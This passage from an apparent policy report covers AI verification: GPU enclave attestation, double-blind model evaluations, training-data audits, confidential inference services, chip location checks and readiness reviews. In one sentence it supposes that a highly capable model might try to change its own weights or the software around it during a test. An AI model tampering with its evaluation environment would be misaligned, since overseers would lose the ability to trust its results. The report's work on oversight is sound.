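If *p* is 10%, going from one machine to three reduces the chance of a forged result from 10% to 0.1% but raises the chance of a leak from 10% to about 27%. The failures are also unlikely to be fully independent, because DDRop affected both Intel and AMD processors, and servers from either vendor may contain the same NVIDIA GPUs. Using several machines therefore suits open models and public tests, where there is nothing to leak. A developer with secret material may reasonably prefer one well-guarded machine.

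A tamper-evident enclosure would address the physical attacks more directly, since an attacker would have to open it to reach the memory. To protect attestation, the enclosure would have to contain the server's main processor, its memory and the GPUs. The guarantee processor design seals the AI chip and its small monitor together but would leave out the main processor, from which TEE.fail took its keys. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats the size of the enclosure as a separate design question. A larger enclosure would make cooling and repairs even harder. It also would not stop software-only attacks like Fabricked and Mior, so the verifier would still have to insist on patched machines.

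## Pilots of private access to models and datasets

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source privacy software, has taken part in two pilots that used GPU enclaves to run a test between separate organisations. The first, in 2024, used stand-in data, and the second, in 2026, used real secrets from both sides.

### A rehearsal with public data

OpenMined says it was already working with the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce before the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was set up. In 2024 it ran a small test with staff from AISI and Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues (2024) say that, to their knowledge, this was the first practical test of H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. Other researchers had already studied how well enclaves keep secrets, but it was not yet known whether two organisations could agree on a computation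 and carry it out together.

The pilot used public substitutes, so neither side risked exposing private material. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential tests. Each organisation set up its own server with PySyft, OpenMined's software for letting outsiders run approved code on data they cannot see. A third copy of PySyft ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, in an enclave that combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The organisations also had to change their firewalls to let in each other's traffic.

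A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and dataset, which had the right format but invented contents. The researcher then submitted the code with rules about which inputs it could take, when it could run and who would get the results. Both organisations read and signed the code, and could check the enclave's attestation for themselves. They sent the model and the five rows to the enclave only after these steps. The enclave returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

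With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of that time. People spent the rest preparing, reviewing and approving the computation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also listed as something to measure the time each organisation needed to approve its participation, but they give no figure. For a company with real secrets to protect, that approval would probably take much longer than the call.

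The rehearsal left several problems unsolved. The outside researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Nobody had tested a cluster of enclaves, where the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model. Participants also found the security evidence too technical and wanted something like the lock icon that browsers show for secure connections. Because all the data was public, neither organisation had to decide whether it trusted the enclave with anything valuable.

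### Real secrets on both sides

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation, meaning that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first of two evaluations, using prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI as a nonprofit to set standards for AI audits. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran the second evaluation, using its own private prompts designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

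Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was fairly old by the time of the announcement. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of it to June 2025, and Google already had a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, when it published *Model Evaluation* (2026) in March. The model ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. If that memory held all its weights at 16 bits each, it had fewer than 40 billion parameters. But the model's weights were a trade secret, unlike GPT-2's.

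#### From mock interface to result

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in their technical report:

1. The developer publishes a mock interface to the model. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test code. The parties can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
2. One party rents a GPU enclave and starts it with PySyft installed.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and checks that it is running the expected software.
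4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code. Both use encrypted connections, and both may black out parts of their code.
5. Each party reads the other's code. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the blacked-out parts call only approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers.
6. Both parties approve the computation. PySyft runs nothing until it has both approvals.
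7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand. It then shuts down.

Joint approval gives the evaluator in a double-blind evaluation some control over how often the developer takes the test, because each attempt needs the evaluator's consent. This addresses a real abuse. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues, which found that one leading lab had tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best score.

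#### What the evaluators ran

MLCommons took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives harmful replies. The prompts covered hazards including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Outside suppliers had written them under nondisclosure agreements. No model had ever processed them, and they had not been widely seen, even in the working groups that defined the hazards.

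AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies. AVERI could therefore reuse the prompts on Google's next model, which would have been risky if it had sent them through the ordinary interface.

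In the general design, the evaluator receives only overall figures from the enclave, but here AVERI seems to have received every reply. This did Google little harm, because customers could already query the same model. The attestation can verify how the enclave produced the replies, but not the judgements AVERI's staff made afterwards, so members of the public relying on the score would have to trust AVERI's marking.

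In the technical report, Trask and colleagues report no results or prompt counts for either evaluation, and they give the AILuminate version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. The announcements from Google DeepMind and OpenMined contain no results either. For AVERI's test, at least, this may be because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid publishing results from any part of the benchmark unless MLCommons has issued them as official. That would not explain the missing results on Singapore's own prompts.

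Without results, outsiders cannot tell how the model behaved or whether keeping the prompts secret made any difference. A future pilot could measure the effect of secrecy by mixing unused prompts with similar ones that have circulated for years. If the model did much better on the old prompts, it had probably been trained on them.

Trask and colleagues also don't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to its customers. AVERI could have looked for a mismatch by sending harmless prompts to both the enclave and Google's public service and comparing the replies statistically, much as Karvonen and colleagues did to detect swapped models. This comparison would be rougher than theirs because the public service may add its own instructions and filters.

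#### What AVERI had to take on trust

Google developed the model, wrote the code that ran it and owned the cloud it ran on. The model's weights never left Google's infrastructure, so the enclave's hardest task was to keep the evaluators' prompts from Google. All three security limits that Trask and colleagues report weaken the protection of those prompts.

The most important limitation is that some of Google's code ran without anyone inspecting it or checking it against the list. The blackout method depends on open-source functions, but Gemini's code also uses Google's own functions, and replacing them all would have been too much engineering work for the project. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Code that nobody outside Google has checked could in principle save the prompts or send them out. Other layers of the enclave's software may have made this impossible, but Trask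 and colleagues don't report testing them with hostile code.

The operating system, too, could be only partly checked. It came from Google's Confidential Space, a service for running sensitive workloads that several parties share. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and an outside body has validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so an outsider who repeats it without them gets a different file. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the system Google had published, but could not rebuild that system to confirm that it came from the published source code.

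Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues instead recommend that each participant check the chip maker's signature directly, without relying on a central service.

These gaps matter less if the evaluator mainly fears that someone will accidentally copy the prompts into a training set. That is much less likely when the prompts are readable only inside an enclave that shuts down after the test. To steal them deliberately, Google would have to plant code that leaks them, publish a false build or attack its own servers, and hide this from its partners. Few companies would risk that to improve a safety benchmark score, so the arrangement was a reasonable improvement for AVERI over relying on a promise. A regulator that suspected Google of cheating would have good reason to ask for a different host and code it could check.

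Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a highly capable model tried to change its own weights or the software around it during a test, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. Ordinary attestation would not detect such a change by itself, because the chip measures software as it loads. The enclave would have to keep measuring itself throughout the test.

#### Lawyers, reviewers and money

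Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of any slowdown from the hardware. The 2024 timings are consistent with this, though they come from a tiny test, and the 2026 report does not give the hours or costs involved. The report's slowdown figure of less than 5% comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not from the Gemini test. Some independent tests of a single H100 found larger slowdowns, but none large enough to make the hardware the bottleneck.

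Some of the human work should shrink with practice, because two organisations can reuse a contract and need to review the basic software only when it changes. But a new model may bring new code that needs its own review. Trask and colleagues hope that standard procedures will eventually make checking an enclave as simple as looking for the lock icon in a browser. That icon works because browser makers maintain lists of the bodies they trust to issue certificates. For audits, someone would have to maintain a similar list of trusted software measurements.

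Who should pay for audits is also unsettled. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no payment for the pilot. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from several of the companies, including Google DeepMind. Brundage, who is also the corresponding author of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a framework for outside audits, suggested two ways to finance auditing on a larger scale. Companies could pay into a common fund, or each could pay for its own audit but not choose the auditor.

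The main accounts of the pilot come from people who took part in it. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and OpenMined names Google among PySyft's early funders. No independent evaluator has yet described how well the system works in practice or how much of Google's code they could read.

Secret tests are harder to check for mistakes, and better hardware would not change that. Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks keep models from training on the test but raise problems of trust. Researchers can find mistakes in a public benchmark by reading it. In a double-blind evaluation, even the developer cannot read the prompts, although it has the strongest motive to find a badly worded question or an unfair judgement. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing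 a random sample of prompts after each test and replacing them with new ones.

### Asking questions about training data

Testing a model shows what it does, and its training data can help explain why. But according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, auditors usually work through a model's public interface and rarely get to examine the data. With access to the data, they could look for instructions for making weapons, people's private records, or questions from a test the model later passed.

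For now, outsiders depend mostly on what developers choose to publish. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores Google's disclosures, including whether it names the web crawlers that collect its training data and explains how websites can opt out. Readers can see whether Google has published this information, but they need access to the data to verify it.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration project with EleutherAI, a research group known for training open language models. The project showed how outside evaluators could query a non-public training dataset without needing access to the model or to the sensitive data itself.

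A query system of this kind can follow the same steps as the model tests. The developer publishes mock records with the same fields as the real ones, and the auditor uses them to write a program. After the developer reviews the program, it runs on the real data and releases only the answer.

If neither side minds the other reading the program, the developer can run it on its own computers, although the auditor then has to trust that it ran on the real data. An enclave is more useful when the auditor has secrets too. Suppose an auditor wants to know how many of its 5,000 private test questions are in the developer's training data, but neither side will show its data to the other. A program inside an enclave could load both, search for matches and report only how many it found. Matches would be more direct evidence of a leaked test than a suspiciously high score. The enclave could also sign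 a hash of the dataset, though the auditor would still need evidence that the model had trained on that dataset and on nothing else.

#### What the answers give away

Answers that each look harmless can together reveal a secret. An auditor might ask how many documents in a dataset mention a certain company, then ask again with one news site left out. If the answers are 40,000 and 31,000, the auditor learns that the dataset contains 9,000 such documents from that site, and perhaps that the developer had a licence it never announced.

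Statisticians have a standard defence against this kind of subtraction when the secret is a single person's record. It is called differential privacy, and it adds random noise to each answer so that no one record can change the outcome much. A method *A* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers *S*,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

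A smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, so ε = 0.1 would typically shift the answer by about 10.

The noise that differential privacy adds is an acceptable trade-off for a count of 40,000, but it makes a count of 3 useless. An auditor looking for a handful of documents about nerve agents needs the exact number. Many developers most want to hide which sources they used and in what proportions, but differential privacy is designed to leave such totals almost intact. A developer would therefore want to restrict which questions an auditor can ask and how many. The auditor would want those restrictions in writing before the audit starts, so that the developer cannot refuse a question because it dislikes the likely answer.

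#### Two models from health research

Medical researchers faced a similar problem earlier, because they need patients' records but usually have no right to copy them. OpenSAFELY, a platform built by researchers in 2020 to study COVID-19, lets approved users analyse the records of family doctors in England without taking any away. Users write their code using dummy data. The platform runs the code where the real records are stored, and trained staff check the resulting tables for anything that could identify a patient. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code and a log of what has run.

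The platform is in routine use and does not need a GPU enclave, but it relies on trusting the organisations that hold the patients' records. They are not under investigation and gain nothing by falsifying an answer. An AI audit lacks that trust, because the developer might run the query on a cleaned-up copy. A public log like the platform's would still be useful, since it would show how many queries the auditor had made and which the developer had refused. If the queries contained secret test questions, the log could hold hashes of the queries until the auditor retired the questions.

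MedPerf, which belongs to MLCommons, tests medical AI models on data that never leaves the institution holding it. Developers send their model to each institution, which runs it and returns the results. This protects patients' privacy, but a company with a valuable model may not want to send it to dozens of hospitals. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's Confidential Space, the same service that ran the Gemini tests. Alexandros Karargyris and Rene Kolga, whose work on MedPerf Trask and colleagues cite, also co-wrote the Gemini report. Google DeepMind's claim to a world first therefore applies to frontier-class models, since medical researchers were also using enclaves to protect both a model and the data it was tested on.

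The enclave pilots of 2024 and 2026 did not examine training data, and a frontier developer's dataset would be far larger than the test sets they used. The PAL\*M prototype took about 2.4 milliseconds to hash each record it read from disk, so one machine would need about 278 days to hash a hypothetical dataset of 10 billion documents. A thousand machines could divide the work and finish in under seven hours, because they can combine their partial hashes afterwards. Searching the text would take more time, but a developer that can afford to train on 10 billion documents can also afford to search them. Persuading the developer to load the complete dataset and let an outsider choose the questions would be harder.

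## Evidence from commercial use

Each double-blind pilot needed a team to prepare it. Companies that sell private AI services need attestation to work without that help every time a customer sends a request. Several now run such services on much the same hardware as the pilots, and some let outsiders inspect the software.

### Private AI services

#### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for the AI models on its phones and computers. The user's device acts as the verifier, and Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Apple publishes every production version and records it in a transparency log. If Apple secretly altered the software, its measurement would match no entry in the log, and devices would not send data. Apple could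 log the altered version, but then anyone could find and study it.

According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), outsiders can inspect each release of Apple's Private Cloud Compute software, check that the log is consistent, run the software on a Mac and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple has released source code for only some components, so researchers have to study the rest in compiled form, which is slower.

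*Security Research on Private Cloud Compute* (Tsai, 2024) quotes Apple's statement that outside auditors and selected researchers had early access to these tools. Apple did not say in that statement what they had found. Apple also pays people who report flaws. According to AppleInsider, the top reward is $1 million, for anyone who can run code of their choice on the system.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute at first ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that could also be useful in governance. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, so a key stolen from some other Intel machine should be useless unless the attacker can get that machine added to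 the ledger. The attestation also relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak user data, so an attacker with only Intel's keys, like those the TEE.fail researchers extracted, should fail.

NVIDIA wrote in June that its GPUs were already in use in the service. Apple said that the Google Cloud version would gain its full protections gradually during a summer preview. It also said it would publish the software and let researchers test live machines. Apple still keeps the ledger and decides which software its devices trust. This suits a user who trusts Apple more than Google, but a regulator investigating Apple would want someone else to keep the ledger.

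#### Microsoft, Cohere and Anthropic

Microsoft's confidential inferencing service runs a language model in a protected virtual machine on the Azure cloud. According to Bicakci, Microsoft provides a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, and anyone can verify an attestation against that policy. But Microsoft decides what to approve, and Bicakci's description of the service is weaker evidence than an outside inspection would be.

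According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI company Cohere, its Model Vault Encrypted service sends attestation evidence to Intel's attestation service to be checked, and a customer can look at the result before sending any data. If the server has an Intel processor, Intel is checking evidence about its own hardware.

Anthropic has published a design and not a service. It worked on the design with the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and they released a full report, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), in June of that year. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* summarises how it would work:

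1. Prompts and weights stay encrypted on most of the server, where engineers can change the software often.
2. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine. A security chip measures each stage as that machine starts.
3. A key server checks the measurements and releases the decryption keys only if they are right.
4. The loader decrypts the data, passes it to the AI chip and encrypts the reply. It accepts only programs that carry a signature showing that several engineers have reviewed them.

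Anthropic said it was in the early stages of building a system like this, so outsiders can criticise its description but can't test the system itself. Some AI chips couldn't yet share encrypted memory with a processor. Until they could, Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure their buildings and the software that separates virtual machines.

The design could do more than protect privacy. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the loader's code and run their own key servers. It also suggests that the loader could refuse to run a model without a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests. An auditor with its own key server could in principle stop a model from running on software the auditor had not approved. This would work only if the developer gave up every other copy of the weights, or at least every other way to decrypt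 them.

#### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer that sends its model to a customer's servers wants similar control over the keys. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. The weights are sent encrypted, and a key broker releases the key only after the customer's machine proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The developer can later withdraw access.

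The evidence that the standard works is mixed. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration uses no protected hardware. It runs the broker and the customer's machine in a single ordinary program, with synthetic evidence in place of a chip's report and a placeholder in place of the key. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Running the demonstration and the test suite shows that the standard's logic is consistent, but finding out whether the protection holds would require a separate test on real machines.

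### Why a regulator gains less than a customer

The services in operation show that ordinary devices can check attestations routinely and that a company can publish every version of a large AI service. This is encouraging for private testing, because an evaluator who sends secret questions to an enclave is in nearly the same position as someone who sends a private message to Apple's servers.

Both of them hold something the operator wants. If the check fails, they send nothing, and the operator loses the business. A regulator checking compute use can't do this, because the developer already has the chips, the code and the data. A forbidden job can still run on a machine that produces no valid attestation. The regulator therefore needs a law or treaty that penalises missing reports, and a way to detect them.

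Commercial services don't solve the completeness problem either. Even if the users of a private chat service verified every reply, the regulator would learn nothing from this about the developer's other chips.

Commercial operators also have different motives from a developer hiding a training run. Apple pays outside researchers to find flaws because it wants customers to believe its privacy promise. A developer hiding a training run would keep any flaw it found secret, and could use the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their guarantees. Years of reliable commercial service are therefore weak evidence about how well the same hardware would resist attacks by its owner.

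### Measuring how far away a chip is

Governments also want to know whether an exported chip is still where the buyer said it would be. Of the hardware checks, location checks are the closest to official use. The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but many still get there. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were as fast as H100s, a developer could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days with about a fifteenth of them.

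The most promising method times a signal:

1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* to the chip can be at most

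*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 kilometres

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. It could still be in Malaysia or part of Indonesia, so the check doesn't identify the country. Adding servers in other cities would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

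An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. Radio is somewhat faster than fibre, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious verifier could assume that speed instead, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres and still rule out Hainan.

A slow reply proves very little, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays. Signing time counts too: if the chip takes 20 milliseconds to sign, that adds 2,000 kilometres to the limit. The verifier can safely subtract those 20 milliseconds only if it is sure that nobody could sign faster.

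The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that this method is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and that developers could probably build a version that needed only new software for less than $1 million, including several years of operation.

### What location checks can catch

CSET's 2026 assessment, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five kinds of method: in-person inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes signal timing. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria.

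They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of signal timing and physical inspections. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any scenario. But Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal timing has serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. In CSET's view, location checks can produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. Nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

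Avellar and Grunewald also rate signal timing as highly effective, but point out that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip that doesn't respond may be on its way to China or waiting to be installed. They suggest timing signals continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

Inspections alone can fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of sending servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Signal timing would have made this deception harder, because a replica has no chip to sign a reply.

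A smuggler could make a missing chip appear to be at its approved address by extracting its key and leaving a copy on a computer there. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised up to 100% of GPUs correctly in small tests. Exporters would need it to work on hundreds of thousands of similar chips, and against people trying to imitate one.

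### NVIDIA's software and statements

Some companies already track their own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, does something similar with its AI chips to protect them from theft. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. NVIDIA confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Fleet Intelligence gives customers information about their own chips, which a smuggler would have no reason to share.

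In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, publicly called the compulsory tracking rules then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors those rules, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's account of the interview. NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source, but his account fits what NVIDIA has confirmed about its own software.

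NVIDIA has also changed its account of the problem. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In October 2026 the company still described the known diversion as insignificant, according to *NVIDIA*, an article on the Greek site Techblog (Vlachakis, 2026). On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that smuggling was happening and that the supply chain had "sources of leakages" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). The proposed law would leave much of the checking to exporters, but a company that profits from each sale has mixed motives for finding out where its chips end up.

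### US legislation

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version would require exporters of advanced AI chips to build in "chip security mechanisms" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says companies would hold the chips' location data and notify the authorities only if they had such evidence.

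A House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The department would choose among options that include signal timing, periodic inspections and signed declarations by companies. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports the point.

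*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July to put this bill and two other chip measures into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Banking Committee's chair, Tim Scott, signalled support on 3 December. Five days later, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it that week. The tracking requirements were not yet law at that point.

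Buyers abroad may not want chips that send data to an American company. Chinese regulators cited the US proposals when they summoned NVIDIA in the summer of 2025 over claims that it could track its chips and disable them remotely (Fortune, 2025). A government will have the same suspicion of a check that another government imposes on its data centres, even if the check reveals only distance. Two governments that wanted to verify an agreement would probably have to choose the servers and inspect the software together.

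### The right place and the wrong work

A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. A GPU in an approved Malaysian data centre responds to a timing signal in the same way whether it is forecasting the weather or training a forbidden model. Its user may not be in Malaysia, because a Chinese company can rent the chip over the internet. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new defence bill would address remote access separately, by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of AI chips. To enforce such a rule, officials would have to use cloud companies' customer checks and billing records to find out who was using each chip.

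For compute verification, a location check can only help with the list of chips. A regulator that knows where each exported chip is can ask about any that are missing and compare the number at a site with the number its owner declares. Foster intends to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to prove it was licensed before it could connect. That would give a government some control over who runs the chip, but the licensed owner could still use it to train a model in secret.

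## How expert reviews judge readiness and what critics object to

By 2026, several reviews had judged how close these mechanisms were to use in governance. Ansari's review, from April 2026, was the most detailed and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a production system or functional prototype exists, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research. It "requires R&D" if it looks plausible but has no working prototype, and it is "speculative" if nobody has shown a clear way to build it.

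Most of the deployable mechanisms, such as cloud billing records, power monitoring, export controls and physical inspections, work from outside the chip. On-chip meters, training transcripts and the FlexHEG design all require R&D. Ansari then matched the mechanisms to four settings: a national regulator, an agreement between two states, a treaty with its own inspectors, and companies regulating themselves. A national regulator could begin with existing mechanisms. A treaty could use inspections and power monitoring immediately, but it would depend mainly on mechanisms that nobody has built yet.

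A month later, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a one-day workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development (AViD) for more than 100 researchers and engineers. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), many of the methods were not ready for use at scale, but participants thought that advances in enclaves, cryptographic proofs and formal methods (mathematical proofs that software or hardware meets its specification) were making them feasible.

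| Review | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| O'Gara and colleagues | Workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, August 2024 | Promising, but tamper resistance, privacy, cost and flexibility need more research |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Analysis of possible treaties under pessimistic assumptions, July 2025 | States cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort |
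| Ansari | One author's reading of published papers, April 2026 | The mechanisms that treaties need most are the least mature |
| *AViD Workshop 2026* | Talks and discussions, May 2026 | Many methods are not ready at scale, but are becoming feasible |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Comparison of eight treaty proposals, July 2026 | States could control known chips, but would struggle to find small hidden sites |

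The reviews broadly agree that no single mechanism is enough and that verifiers should combine hardware with inspections and other outside evidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people and papers recur across the reviews and the proposals they assess. Onni Aarne helped design FlexHEG, co-wrote the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, and led the 2024 study from which Ansari takes the main timeline. James Petrie, FlexHEG's lead designer, co-wrote the paper by O'Gara and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including one that Koopmanschap co-wrote and the Oxford report. Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are personal assessments, not the results of a formal expert survey.

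### Why the timelines differ

Ansari expects leading chip companies to take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and expects another four years to pass before enough new chips have replaced the old ones. Ansari puts the total at six to eight years or more.

*Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic mainly because it relies on different hardware, namely the confidential mode of existing chips or new devices on the network cables. It suggests that engineers might design, build and install such devices after several months of focused work, since nobody would have to replace the AI chips. But it also says that many questions remain about how hard it would be to install them at scale, how much it would cost and how long it would take. The estimate of a few years for the whole system assumes that major governments want it, and there is little sign of that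 so far.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider an arrangement that needs even less new technology to control the chips that inspectors know about. Inspectors stay at each data centre, cameras and sensors monitor the machines, and the inspectors cut the power if they can't verify what a machine is doing. This could work with today's equipment, but cutting the power would be a very expensive way to resolve a doubtful reading. Koopmanschap and Barten left out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which might stop such an agreement before any technical problem did.

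Ansari also argues that time is limited, because governments can require new features in AI chips only while a handful of companies in allied countries make nearly all the chips. This leverage fades by about 2032 in one of Ansari's scenarios and by about 2036 in the other. Work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034, which could be too late in the first scenario. Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried, and expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years.

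### Ratings that later work has overtaken

Some of Ansari's evidence was out of date when the paper appeared. It cites a 2024 report for the claim that GPU enclaves can't cover several GPUs, but NVIDIA had released its eight-GPU mode a year before the paper came out. Ansari also lists attestation of AI workloads as a mechanism without a working prototype. PAL\*M and similar systems now provide prototypes for work on a single server, and the pilot with Google DeepMind went further by using real secrets. The rating still fits enclaves that span a training cluster or must resist a hostile owner.

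The AViD workshop's view of enclaves has held up better. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes them as typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Eight B200 GPUs together have about 1.5 terabytes of memory, still too little for the largest models.

Cryptographic proofs have advanced faster. At the time of the workshop, Anthropic had only promised a prototype that could prove which model produced a reply, and the summary described real-time proofs for frontier models as plausible in the coming years. Anthropic has since released FlashProve, which is still expensive to run but fast enough for a modest set of test questions.

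Security research has lowered some judgements of readiness. *Verification for International AI Governance* appeared a few months before the TEE.fail attack, and one of its two main schemes depends on the attestations of existing chips. That scheme may still work, because it also requires both sides to inspect all the hardware and watch it continuously. This should prevent physical attacks, but not software-only attacks. The report's other scheme, which records network traffic, has advanced from an outline to the software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues.

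### Monitoring that could become surveillance

A system that lets inspectors see what AI computers are doing might also let a government see what people do with AI. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that careless versions of these mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. They want researchers to develop optional tools for developers and governments, with rules on what outsiders may see and how they may use the information.

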